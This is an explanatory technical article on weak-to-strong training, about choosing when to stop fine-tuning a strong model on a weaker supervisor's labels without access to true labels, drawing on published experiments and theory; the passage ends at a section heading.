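# When to stop training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels, without true labels

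## The training set-up and the stopping problem

Weak-to-strong training means fine-tuning a capable machine-learning model on labels produced by a less capable one. Fine-tuning is further training, on a particular task, of a model that has already learned from a large body of general data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced this set-up at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as a small-scale stand-in for a problem they expect later, when people will have to train AI systems whose work they can no longer check. They found that the capable model usually becomes more accurate than the model that labelled its data, but can then lose part of that advantage because it picks up more of the labeller's mistakes with further training. Someone therefore has to decide when to stop. This is easy if the correct answers are available, because one can measure accuracy during training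 and keep the best version, but nobody has those answers in the situation Burns and colleagues have in mind.

### Supervisor, student and ceiling

An experiment of this kind needs three models. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model that researchers fine-tune on true labels (the correct answers). The strong student is a larger pretrained model that they fine-tune on the supervisor's predictions, called weak labels. The strong ceiling is another copy of the larger model that they fine-tune on true labels, and its accuracy shows how well the larger model can do the task when its training data has no label errors.

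The weak labels have to come from examples that the supervisor did not train on. If the supervisor labelled its own training examples, it would get many of them right from memory, and the student's training labels would contain fewer mistakes than the supervisor makes on new examples. Burns and colleagues therefore split each language dataset in half, keeping questions with a shared premise in the same half. They trained the supervisor on one half and used its predictions on the other half as weak labels. A weak label can be hard, a single class such as "yes", or soft, a probability such as 0.8 for "yes". Burns and colleagues used soft labels for 22 language datasets, which they turned into yes-or-no tasks, and for reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. For chess puzzles they used hard labels, taking the move that the supervisor rated most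 likely.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the exercise with open models, using Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) as the supervisor and Llama 3 (8 billion) as the student. It split the data into four parts: true labels for training the supervisor, weak labels for training the student, held-out weak labels for deciding when to stop the student's training, and a test set with true labels for scoring all the models. Apart from the ceiling, true labels are used only before the student's training begins and after it ends.

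The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

A PGR of 1 means that the student trained on weak labels did as well as it would have with true labels. At 0 the student is no better than its supervisor, and below 0 it is worse. With students from the GPT-4 family, Burns and colleagues recovered more than 20% of the gap on language tasks even with very weak supervisors, and often more than half with the largest students. In reward modelling they recovered only about 10%.

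PGR exaggerates small differences when the supervisor and the ceiling are close together. If they score 0.88 and 0.90, one percentage point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.5. EleutherAI left out four datasets on which all its models were nearly perfect. It also computed PGR from the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, rather than from accuracy, so its figures are not exactly comparable with accuracy-based ones.

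### Two kinds of overfitting

Overfitting normally means memorising the training examples. A model that sees the same examples many times can learn each answer separately, so its accuracy on them keeps rising while its accuracy on new inputs stalls or falls. More data reduces this problem, and a held-out set helps detect it, because memorised answers don't help on examples the model has never seen.

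A student can also learn its weak supervisor's systematic errors. Suppose the supervisor tends to mark an answer as correct whenever it sounds technical. A student that learns this pattern from the weak labels will apply it to new inputs too, where its true accuracy drops. This can happen without the student memorizing particular examples. More data does not solve the problem, because, as Burns and colleagues point out, a student that fitted an unlimited supply of weak labels would copy its supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero.

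The timing of the decline is good evidence that this is a separate problem. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues trained for a single epoch, so the student saw each example only once. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the epoch ended. When the two models were close in size, the student's accuracy typically rose until the end.

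Another sign of imitation is high agreement, where agreement is the share of inputs on which the student gives the supervisor's answer. A student that was right about everything would agree with a 70% accurate supervisor on 70% of inputs. If agreement is 85% instead, the two make the same mistake on at least 15% of inputs. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so their students were copying some of its errors, even when they were more accurate overall.

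Memorising is not always harmful. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) built an artificial classification task with noisy inputs that carried an easy clue to the class, a hard clue or both. Their supervisor could use only the easy clue, so it guessed on inputs that had only the hard one, and its test accuracy was 0.851. They then trained students on 75, 2,000 and 20,000 of its labels. The student with 75 labels fitted all of them and finished close to the supervisor's accuracy. The student with 2,000 labels still relied heavily on memorised noise, yet it finished above the supervisor. This is called benign overfitting. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also describes it, with a student that fits the supervisor's mistakes on its own training data but does better than the supervisor on the test set.

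In the run with 20,000 labels, by contrast, test accuracy soon came close to perfect, while the student's accuracy on its weak training labels was still about the same as the supervisor's true accuracy. With further training, accuracy on the weak labels rose and test accuracy fell. This is the case in which stopping early clearly helps. Oh and colleagues proved that the early success occurs in their setting, but observed the later decline only in experiments. They also trained that student for 10,000 epochs, so repeated exposure to the same examples, which a single pass would not involve, may have contributed to the decline.

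Experiments on small language models tend to mix the two kinds. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on about 4,000 weakly labelled pairs of replies. As they added epochs, the students' accuracy fell towards the supervisor's, and GPT-2-XL, the largest of the GPT-2 models, dropped below its supervisor's 90.95%. With so few examples, each seen repeatedly, it is hard to say how much of the drop came from memorising and how much from learning the supervisor's habits.

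### The oracle stopping point and stopping regret

During training researchers save copies of the student at intervals. These copies are checkpoints. Anyone who holds true labels can measure the accuracy of each checkpoint on them, and the checkpoint with the highest accuracy is the oracle stopping point. Write A(t) for the true accuracy of checkpoint t, t* for the oracle stopping point and t̂ for the checkpoint that some rule picks. Stopping regret is then

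A(t*) − A(t̂),

or the same difference expressed in PGR. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the rule finds a checkpoint as good as the oracle's.

Take an invented case in which the supervisor's accuracy is 0.70 and the ceiling's is 0.90, so that the gap is 0.20.

| Checkpoint | True accuracy | PGR | Regret in accuracy | Regret in PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 0.78 | 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
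| The rule's pick | 0.79 | 0.09 / 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Oracle stopping point | 0.81 | 0.11 / 0.20 = 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

The rule meets the minimum standard of doing better than training to the end, but it achieves only a third of the possible improvement. Its regret is 0.10 in PGR, or equivalently 0.02 in accuracy, so the unit always has to be stated. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary training with true validation labels, instead divides the regret by the run's best score, which here would give about 2.5%.

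The oracle accuracy tends to be slightly too high because it is the highest of many noisy measurements, and the highest has probably been raised by chance. On a test set of 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.013. Burns and colleagues warn of this upward bias in their own results. Checkpoints from one run answer the same test questions and so share much of their sampling error, which makes the differences between them more reliable than the separate accuracies. Even so, a regret of half a percentage point may be due to chance.

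Burns and colleagues call stopping at this point "cheating" because it requires true labels, which the student is supposed to do without. They use it only to show how much stopping there could help. Compared with training to the end, it raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks.

### Why there are no true labels

In these experiments the true labels exist, but the researchers keep them from the student. The supervisor stands for people, and the student for a system whose work people cannot check. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or whether it was safe to run. Their verdicts would be the training labels, and a test set made by the same reviewers would contain the same sort of errors. Using better experts helps only as long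 as some experts can judge the work. EleutherAI, whose results varied a good deal between datasets, concluded that confirming a good outcome would take a validation signal more reliable than unaided human supervision.

A label-free rule is a stopping rule that uses no true labels. It may use weak labels, measurements from the training set, or the student's answers on unlabelled inputs. No such rule can be right in every case. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved for linear learners that unlabelled data and the supervisors' predictions are not enough, in general, to determine even whether a student beats its supervisor. A label-free rule therefore has to assume something about the supervisor's errors.

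A small model is also an imperfect substitute for a human supervisor. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agree less with their supervisor's errors, which is somewhat reassuring. But a future model trained on enormous amounts of human writing may predict human errors very easily. Its accuracy might then begin to fall sooner, or drop further, than in the experiments so far.

### Halting a run and choosing a checkpoint

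A stopping rule can end a training run early, or it can choose among the saved checkpoints after the full run. Apicella and colleagues call the second approach post-hoc selection.

Rules that halt a run usually have a patience setting. With a patience of 20 epochs, training halts after 20 epochs in a row without improving on the best score so far, and the researcher keeps the checkpoint with that score. A tie does not count as an improvement. In an example from *Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check* (2024), the score is the loss on held-out data, so lower is better. With a patience of 20, training stops at epoch 70 and returns the model from epoch 50. With a patience of 40, it stops at epoch 140 and returns the model from epoch 100, which has a lower loss. If the patience is as long as the whole run, training never halts early and the procedure is the same as post-hoc selection.

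Halting saves computing time but adds the risk of ending the run before the best checkpoint exists. A post-hoc rule can miss the best checkpoint only by ranking another one above it. Apicella and colleagues compared the two approaches on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections, with the halting rule stopping after 20 epochs without improvement (a patience of 20). For post-hoc selection, ranking checkpoints by the measure of interest, such as validation accuracy, often worked as well as or better than ranking them by validation loss. When the measure of interest was used for halting, it could leave larger gaps to the best checkpoint. One likely reason is that accuracy moves in steps, so it can stay flat long enough to trigger a halt while the loss is still improving. A rule that chooses well among finished checkpoints may therefore be unreliable for halting a run.

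Weak-to-strong runs are short by comparison. Burns and colleagues trained for two epochs on language tasks and one on reward modelling, and EleutherAI trained for three, so it will often be practical to complete the run and choose a checkpoint afterwards. How often the researchers save checkpoints matters more. If true accuracy peaks partway through the first epoch and they save only at the end of each epoch, no stopping rule can find the peak. The oracle stopping point will miss it too, since it is only the best saved checkpoint, so the measured regret will understate the accuracy actually lost.

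## How much accuracy a wrong stopping point costs

Burns and colleagues are still the main source of figures on this. The table lists the gains they measured from using true labels to decide when to stop training, along with the training settings. Batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each update.

| | Language tasks | Reward modelling | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
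| Epochs | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Batch size | 32 | 220 | 32 |
| Stopping rule in the main results | Accuracy on held-out weak labels | None | None |
| PGR gain of true-label stopping over the end of training | About 15 points | About 5 points | Not reported |
| PGR gain of true-label stopping over weak-label stopping | About 10 points | Not reported | Not reported |

Only the language tasks had a label-free rule to compare with the oracle. The rule stopped training based on the student's accuracy on held-out weak labels. It gained roughly 5 of the 15 available points, falling about 10 points short of the best checkpoint. The main language results already include this modest gain, while those for reward modelling and chess come from the end of training.

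Poor stopping explains only a small part of the disappointing result on reward modelling. The students usually recovered about 10% of the gap there, so another 5 points from better stopping would leave about 85% unrecovered. But better stopping still helped when the student improved for other reasons. Burns and colleagues also trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without showing it which replies people preferred, before giving it the weak labels. This step alone raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, and adding true-label stopping brought PGR to between 30% and 40%.

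The evidence for chess is only indirect. The students trained for five epochs on 50,000 puzzles, which gave them plenty of opportunity to memorise individual answers and to learn the supervisor's habits. Some students with much weaker supervisors ended up finding the right move less often than the same model did before fine-tuning. If the model before fine-tuning counts as the first checkpoint, the best stopping point in those runs came before the end of training, but the size of the regret is unknown.

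How much accuracy these gains in PGR add depends on the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. If the gap is 20 percentage points, 15 points of PGR add 3 points of accuracy, or 30 more correct answers in every 1,000. If the gap is 5 points, they add 0.75 points, or 7 to 8 more correct answers in every 1,000.

### How accuracy changes during training

The average gains include both runs where accuracy kept rising and runs where it peaked early. When the models were close in size and accuracy kept rising, the last checkpoint was the best or close to it, so stopping early could only do harm. Accuracy losses came mainly from runs where the student was much larger than its supervisor, and in those runs the student's accuracy often began to fall within the first epoch.

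Burns and colleagues found this pattern in both reward modelling and the language tasks. The language students saw each example twice, so some of the 15-point loss may come from ordinary memorising in the second epoch. The larger loss on language tasks does not show that students copied their supervisors more there, because the tasks, the number of epochs and the batch size all differed.

These curves are hard to turn into a prediction for a new run. Burns and colleagues do not name a size ratio at which accuracy begins to fall. They also replaced the names of the language datasets with numbers in their plots, for confidentiality, so outside readers cannot tell which tasks had an early peak.

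### What the medians hide

The figures of 5 and 15 points come from medians over many pairs of models and, for the language tasks, many datasets. A median can be small even when some runs lose a great deal. If five pairs lose 0, 0, 5, 20 and 40 points of PGR between their best and final checkpoints, the median loss is 5 points. The two pairs with the largest losses probably have the widest gaps between supervisor and student, which would make them the most similar to people supervising a far more capable system.

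The language results show some of this effect. Over all pairs, true-label stopping beat weak-label stopping by about 10 points. For pairs with a large gap in size, the advantage was about 15 points. This figure is easy to confuse with the 15-point gain over the end of training, which applies to all pairs. A reader who wants to know how far weak-label stopping lands from the best checkpoint when the student is much stronger should use the 15-point figure for large gaps. (It applies to ordinary fine-tuning; with the confidence loss, a change to the training objective, the advantage was only about 5 points.)

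Burns and colleagues plotted the median PGR of the best checkpoints beside the median PGR of the final ones, but the gap between those medians can differ from the median loss per run. For example, if three runs have best PGRs of 20%, 30% and 40% and final PGRs of 20%, 10% and 35%, the medians are 30% and 20%, a gap of 10 points. The runs lost 0, 20 and 5 points, so their median loss is only 5. The published gains are therefore a fair guide to the overall scale of the problem, but not to what a typical run loses.

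The gains are also probably a little too high, because the best checkpoint's score has the upward bias that Burns and colleagues warn of. The scores of the final checkpoint and the checkpoint chosen by weak-label stopping do not have this bias, so it inflates the gain over each. It is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because noise alone would not make accuracy rise steadily for closely matched pairs and fall for widely separated ones.

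### Mistakes that earlier stopping cannot undo

High agreement between student and supervisor can make late stopping seem to lose more accuracy than it does. A student may get a hard question wrong because it doesn't know the answer, and would have done so even with perfect training labels. In a yes-or-no task there is only one wrong answer, so whenever both models are wrong they agree, and the student's error looks like imitation.

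For example, suppose the supervisor gets 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and the student also gets 21 of those 30 wrong. If a copy of the student trained on true labels still gets 15 of the 30 wrong, the weak labels account for a net loss of only about 6 correct answers, not 21. Stopping earlier might recover some of those 6. The other 15 mistakes reflect the limits of the model or the training method.

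Shared mistakes are especially likely when the two models are similar. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similar each supervisor was to its student before the student had seen any weak labels, then tested whether this similarity predicted how much the student would gain. Errors the two models share at that stage cannot come from weak-to-strong training. A researcher who measures agreement only after training cannot separate these errors from the ones the student learned from its supervisor.

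The objection also makes it less reassuring that larger students repeat fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. They may do so partly because they know more of the answers, and not because they resist imitation better. A large student could lose more correct answers to imitation and still share fewer mistakes with its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 100 questions. A small student gets 20 of them right at its peak and 15 at the end of training, while a large student gets 60 right at its peak and 45 at the end. The large student finishes with fewer shared mistakes (55 against 85), but it has lost 15 correct answers, compared with 5 for the small one. Repeating few of the supervisor's mistakes at the end of training therefore doesn't guarantee that the student stopped at the right time.

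PGR partly accounts for difficulty, because the strong ceiling also gets hard questions wrong. A question that the large model would get wrong however good its labels were does not widen the gap the student is supposed to close. Still, the reward-modelling results show that late stopping does not explain all of the remaining gap between the student and the ceiling.

Question difficulty may explain why accuracy peaks at 81% rather than 95%, but it cannot explain a fall from that peak to 78% by the end of training, because the test questions and the size of the student stay the same throughout the run. If accuracy falls this way, the student is getting some questions wrong that it answered correctly earlier.

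With true labels, a researcher can check where those answers went. In a yes-or-no task, let R be the share of questions that both models get right, and let C be the share that the student gets right and the supervisor gets wrong. If the supervisor's accuracy is p, then

accuracy = R + C

agreement = R + (1 − p − C)

The term in brackets is the share of questions that both models get wrong. Since p does not change during the student's training, the change in C between two checkpoints is

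change in C = (change in accuracy − change in agreement) / 2

Suppose accuracy falls by 3 percentage points after the peak while agreement rises by 5. R has then risen by 1 point because the student gets slightly more questions right where the supervisor was right, and C has fallen by 4 because it gets fewer right where the supervisor was wrong. Imitation should produce this pattern. If accuracy and agreement instead fall by the same amount, C has not changed, and the student is getting worse on questions the supervisor answers correctly. That would suggest general damage from fine-tuning rather than copying.

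The evidence on agreement during training suggests that students get worse because they learn to imitate the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues tracked agreement on three datasets and often saw the student generalise well at first and then learn the supervisor's errors. When they trained students on labels with the same error rate but randomly placed mistakes, generalisation often kept improving to the end. If long fine-tuning were harmful in itself, these students should have got worse too.

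### Does the early peak appear in newer models?

To confirm the early peak in a current open model, a researcher would have to measure the student's true accuracy at several points during a weak-to-strong run, preferably with a much weaker supervisor. Few published studies seem to do this. Most later experiments report one score per run, which cannot show whether the student was more accurate at an earlier checkpoint.

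EleutherAI found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets it could use, but it does not report how the student's true performance changed during training. None of its attempts to improve the training method helped consistently, so it suggested that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, regret must be small at the checkpoints it chose. However, it did not try stopping on true labels, so it did not test whether a different stopping point would have improved accuracy.

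*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* covers more models, with 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks. It measures how much each student gained by the end of training and tests whether similarity to the supervisor predicted that gain, but it doesn't plot accuracy during training. It also trains every student with the confidence loss, so even a plot showing a small fall would be weak evidence about how much accuracy falls in ordinary fine-tuning.

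Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to supervise students of about 70 billion parameters on mathematics problems in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*. With the usual method, a Llama 3 student recovered only 7% of the performance gap on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems. Shi and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting on the supervisor's wrong answers. Removing the labels on which the supervisor was least consistent raised this to 99%, which is good evidence that label quality mattered. It doesn't show that accuracy peaked early, because a low final score could come from a student that improved and then declined, or from one that never improved much.

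In the same experiment, a large change in PGR can correspond to a small change in accuracy. The reported scores imply that the supervisor solved about 74.8% of the 1,319 test problems and the ceiling about 80.4%, a gap of 5.6 percentage points. A stopping regret of 15 points of PGR would then be about 11 problems, less than one standard error of a single accuracy measurement. To detect an early peak reliably here, researchers would need a larger test set, repeated runs, or a comparison of the individual answers at each checkpoint.

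A project at Anthropic suggests that the training method can matter far more than the stopping point. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a pair of Qwen models and reached a PGR of 0.23. AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work. That 74-point improvement is much larger than the 5 to 15 points Burns and colleagues gained from better stopping. These are final scores, though, so they don't show how much better stopping would have raised the 0.23 result.

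*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of intermediate versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models. The versions differ in how much general pre-training they had received before they saw any weak labels, so the results show when a model becomes good enough to outperform its supervisor, not when its fine-tuning should end. The paper also proves that, in a simplified mathematical model where the student sees each example once, guaranteed performance improves at first and then levels off at a point that depends on the supervisor's bias. This result alone gives no reason to expect late stopping to reduce accuracy, though training a student that has levelled off wastes computing time.

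True accuracy fell in two of the experiments described in the previous section. Oh and colleagues saw a fall in small image-style networks on artificial data, and students from the GPT-2 and Pythia families became less accurate as researchers added epochs. Neither experiment settles the question for current language models. The first did not use language models, and the second used older ones and compared whole epochs on a small dataset, so it could not locate a peak within the first epoch.

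The size of the gap between the models may also matter. EleutherAI estimated pre-training compute by assuming that it grows with the square of the number of parameters. This allows only a rough comparison, since developers now train some small models on very large amounts of text.

| Experiment | Student's parameters relative to supervisor's | Estimated compute ratio | True accuracy during training |
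|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Not disclosed | Up to about 10,000,000 | Reported |
| EleutherAI | 16 times | About 260 | Not reported |
| Shi and colleagues | 9 to 10 times | About 80 to 90 | Not reported |
| Anthropic | 8 times | About 60 | Not reported |

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses pairs that are even closer in size, with students only about two to nine times the size of their supervisors. On this estimate, all the newer experiments fall in the lower part of the range of size gaps that Burns and colleagues studied. They saw accuracy rise until the end of training at the smaller gaps, so a run with one of the newer pairs might show no early peak without contradicting the original finding.

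So there are still few direct measurements of stopping regret, and the most informative ones come from models that outsiders cannot retrain. More would not be hard to get, because all these groups scored their students against true labels and could also save several checkpoints within the first epoch and score them the same way.

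## Why the student often learns the truth first, and when it does not

True accuracy peaks early only if the student learns the correct part of the weak labels faster than the mistakes. The training objective does not favour that order, because it gives wrong and right labels equal weight. Theorists have explained the order by how fast a model learns different components of a function, and by which input features it learns to use. Both explanations rest on assumptions about the supervisor's errors, and where those assumptions fail, the student can learn the errors first.

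### Components learned at different speeds

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed that a student can beat its supervisor in very simple networks with no pre-training, just because it is larger. Their models have two layers, a fixed random one at the bottom and a trained one on top, so a model's strength is its width, the number of neurons. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, worked out the student's error at every moment of training in the same set-up.

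The supervisor fits the true answers as well as its width allows, so its errors come only from having too few neurons. The student is infinitely wide, starts by predicting zero everywhere, and learns from the supervisor's predictions on an unlimited supply of inputs. Because the student has no fixed set of examples to memorise, any rise in its error late in the run must come from copying the supervisor.

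One can break the supervisor's function into components, much as one can break a sound into tones. Each component has a learning speed, ψ, which depends on the network and the inputs but not on the labels. Simple, smooth components have a high speed and intricate ones a low speed. After training for a time t, the student has copied this share of each component:

1 − exp(−ψt)

Time t here means the amount of training, roughly the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. At a speed of 1, the student has copied 63% of a component by t = 1 and 95% by t = 3. At a speed of 0.05, it has copied only 5% and 14% by the same times.

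The formula applies equally to correct and incorrect components. The student does well early on if the truth lies in components it learns quickly and the supervisor's errors lie in components it learns slowly. This happens in Oliveira and Paquette's model if the supervisor is wide enough to learn the target. The supervisor's errors then concentrate on components near the limit of the complexity it can represent, which the student learns more slowly than the target.

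Oliveira and Paquette split the student's squared error into a bias and a variance, defined over many supervisors of the same width, each with different random neurons and its own student. The bias is the error of the average student, and it falls as the students learn the target. The variance is how much the students differ from one another, and it rises as each copies the peculiarities of its own supervisor. If training continues forever, the student's error returns to exactly the supervisor's error.

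### A two-component example

An invented case with two components, e₁ and e₂, shows the effect in numbers. The true answer is e₁. The supervisor's answer is 0.95e₁ + 0.5e₂, so it slightly understates the right component and adds a wrong one. Its squared true error is 0.05² + 0.5² = 0.2525. Let the learning speeds be 1 for e₁ and 0.05 for e₂. At time t the student's squared true error is

[1 − 0.95(1 − exp(−t))]² + [0.5(1 − exp(−0.05t))]²

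where the first term is what the student still lacks of the truth and the second is what it has copied of the error.

| Time | Truth still missing | Error copied | Squared true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.1596 | 0.0006 | 0.160 |
| 3.7 | 0.0054 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0387 | 0.041 |
| Limit | 0.0025 | 0.2500 | 0.2525 |

The best stopping point is near t = 3.7, where the student has about a twentieth of the supervisor's error. By t = 10 the student's error has more than tripled, although it is still far below the supervisor's. The student's distance from the weak labels shrinks the whole time, so that distance alone does not show when the student's error starts to rise.

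Most of the gain depends on the difference in speed. If both components had a speed of 1, the lowest error would be 0.217, near t = 1.7. The student could then only shrink the supervisor's whole answer, which helps a little here because that answer is too large.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a closely related case, ridge regression on inputs that vary equally in all directions. Ridge regression fits a linear model while penalising large weights. Adding this penalty to the student improved on the supervisor only if the supervisor's own penalty was below the best value. Stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty, so its benefit may depend partly on how carefully the supervisor was trained. Moniri and Hassani also found that a student could beat a perfectly tuned supervisor if the student's penalty was lighter on the directions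 that matter for the task, which corresponds to learning the truth faster than the errors.

### What the stopping formula needs

Oliveira and Paquette give an explicit stopping time for targets whose components all have the same complexity:

T = (log m + log(1/L)) / σ²

m is the number of neurons in the supervisor, and log is the natural logarithm. L is the supervisor's squared error against the true answers, scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. σ² is the learning speed of the target's components, written as ψ in the earlier formula.

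The student learns more intricate targets more slowly. Oliveira and Paquette measure intricacy by degree, with higher-degree patterns varying more rapidly across the inputs. For networks with ReLU activation and d-dimensional inputs, the learning speed at degree k scales as 1/d^(k+1), so each extra degree slows learning by a factor of about d.

Someone without true labels knows only m. Measuring L requires comparing the supervisor's labels with the correct answers, and calculating σ² requires knowing how complicated the correct answers are.

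A wrong guess about L changes the stopping time only slightly. With m = 1,000, the numerator of the formula is 9.2 if L is 0.1 and 9.9 if L is 0.05, so the stopping time moves by about 8%. Mistaking a degree-two target for a degree-four one is far worse, because it changes the stopping time by a factor of roughly d². That factor is nearly 800 for 28-dimensional inputs, the largest that Oliveira and Paquette simulated. A researcher might estimate the supervisor's accuracy from easier problems. It is harder to estimate how complicated the truth is for a given student, and for a language task it is not even clear how to define the degree.

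If the supervisor is wide enough to learn every part of the target, however, the stopping time does not have to match the formula exactly. The student does better than the supervisor if it stops at any point after it has learned the target and before it reaches the components at the limit of the supervisor's capacity. Stopping too early is the worse mistake, because a student that stops much too early has hardly learned the target and can have a far larger error than the supervisor, while one that stops too late ends up with about the supervisor's error. A pretrained language model does not start from zero, so it would probably lose less by stopping early than the student in this analysis.

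### The most that stopping can gain

Oliveira and Paquette prove that, even with the best stopping time, the student's squared error is at least the square of the supervisor's squared error. If the supervisor's squared error is 0.1, the student's is at least 0.01.

When the target is a single component, a supervisor that fits the truth as closely as it can understates that component by exactly its error, L. With an error of 0.1, it has 0.9 of the component, and the student can copy no more than 0.9. The missing 0.1 adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the student's error, which the student cannot avoid. The other 0.09 of the supervisor's error lies in wrong components, and the student can avoid most of it by stopping before it copies them.

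For targets of a single degree, stopping at T reduces the student's error to the order of this limit. Oliveira and Paquette prove the limit for formulas that approximate large networks, and their ReLU results also assume that the random features behave like Gaussian ones. Their simulations match the formulas closely. Medvedev and colleagues had already proved a similar limit for the networks themselves.

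The limit applies only to a supervisor that fits the true labels as well as its size allows. The supervisor in the two-component example does not, since scaling its answers down by about 18% would have reduced its error. Its student can therefore reach an error of 0.0125, below the 0.2525² = 0.064 that the limit would give. The limit also applies only to squared error in regression. If a supervisor gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, the limit does not mean its student must get at least 1% wrong.

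### Targets that need two stopping times

Real tasks usually have both simple and complicated parts, and one stopping time may not suit them all. Oliveira and Paquette construct a target from a large degree-two component and a very small degree-four component, with a supervisor wide enough to learn both. The student could reach the square of the supervisor's error if the target had only one of these components, but not when it has both. By the time the student has learned the small degree-four component, it has also copied the degree-four errors that the supervisor makes when it represents the large degree-two component.

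The lowest error the student can reach at any point in training is then proportional to L^(5/3) instead of L². If the supervisor's error is 0.001, the best student's error is about 0.00001 instead of 0.000001, ignoring constant factors. That is still a large improvement on the supervisor, but no stopping rule, even one that uses true labels, could lower the error further.

The problem is more serious if the supervisor has too few neurons to represent the degree-four part at all, because its labels then contain almost no information about that part. Even the best student improves on such a supervisor by at most a constant factor, however large d becomes. Early stopping can keep the student from learning errors that the supervisor added, but it cannot recover the missing part.

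This limitation applies to students trained from scratch. A pretrained student may already have learned some of what its supervisor cannot express, in which case the weak labels only need to specify the task. Moniri and Hassani prove a result of this kind for two-layer networks, in which the student learns an easy, task-specific part from its supervisor and keeps a harder part from pretraining.

### Easy and hard clues

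Oh and colleagues attribute the early peak to the clues each model can use. In their artificial task, 40% of the noisy inputs have only the easy clue, 30% have only the hard clue and 30% have both. The hard clue can appear with a plus or a minus sign and means the same either way. The supervisor is a linear network, in which the two signs cancel out, so it did no better than chance on inputs with only the hard clue and its accuracy was no higher than 0.851.

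The student is a nonlinear network that can use separate filters for the two signs, so it can learn the hard clue. It learns this mainly from inputs that have both clues, which the supervisor labels correctly by using the easy clue. These make up half of all inputs with the hard clue. The supervisor guesses on the other half and gets half of those right, so the hard clue appears with the correct label about three quarters of the time.

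How much the student relies on the clues depends on the amount of data. A clue recurs in many inputs, while the noise in each input is unique. With few examples, the student fits the labels mostly by memorising the noise, which Oh and colleagues call the data-scarce regime. Whether it also learns the hard clue there depends on the size of

n p² ν⁴ / (s⁴ d)

where n is the number of weak labels, p the share of inputs with both clues, ν the strength of the hard clue, s the strength of the noise and d the number of dimensions in each part of the input. If this quantity is large enough, the overfitting is benign, and the student classifies new inputs almost perfectly. If the quantity is too small, the overfitting is harmful, and the student goes on making errors on the inputs that have only the hard clue.

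In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the quantity is about 0.5 for the run with 75 weak labels and 13.5 for the run with 2,000. The proof does not give the exact values at which the outcome changes, but it is consistent with only the student trained on 2,000 labels beating the supervisor. In both runs, accuracy on the training labels at first rose faster than test accuracy. With 2,000 labels, test accuracy later caught up and passed the supervisor's, so stopping that student at the first sign of memorising would have prevented the improvement.

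Only the run with 20,000 labels had an early peak. In this data-abundant regime, the student learns both clues before it memorises much noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at some early point the student gives the true answer on every training example, even where the weak label is wrong. Its training accuracy, measured against the weak labels, then equals the share of those labels that are correct, which suggests a stopping rule based on training accuracy.

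Oh and colleagues suggest that the later decline comes from how the loss weights the examples. Once the student fits an example confidently, that example has little influence on further updates. The student confidently fits the correctly labelled majority first. The mislabelled examples still have a large loss, so they dominate the updates even though there are fewer of them. Some of them have only the hard clue, and these push the student towards linking that clue with the wrong class.

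Oh and colleagues also looked for the effect in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 through 9 to 2% of their normal brightness, filled the borders with noise, and joined the images in pairs, with both digits odd or both even. The models had to tell odd pairs from even ones. The table shows each model's accuracy after 300 epochs of training, averaged over five runs.

| Weak labels | Supervisor accuracy (%) | Student accuracy (%) | Student's gain |
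|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06 | 84.62 | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93 | 88.34 | +2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42 | 88.46 | +2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69 | 87.44 | +0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86 | 86.55 | +0.69 |

The gain rises and then shrinks, as would happen if the students with the most labels had trained past an early peak. But the standard deviation of the students' scores between runs was 1.2 to 4 percentage points, so the shrinkage could be chance. These are also final scores, so they don't show whether any student was better at an earlier checkpoint.

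### Students that fit every weak label

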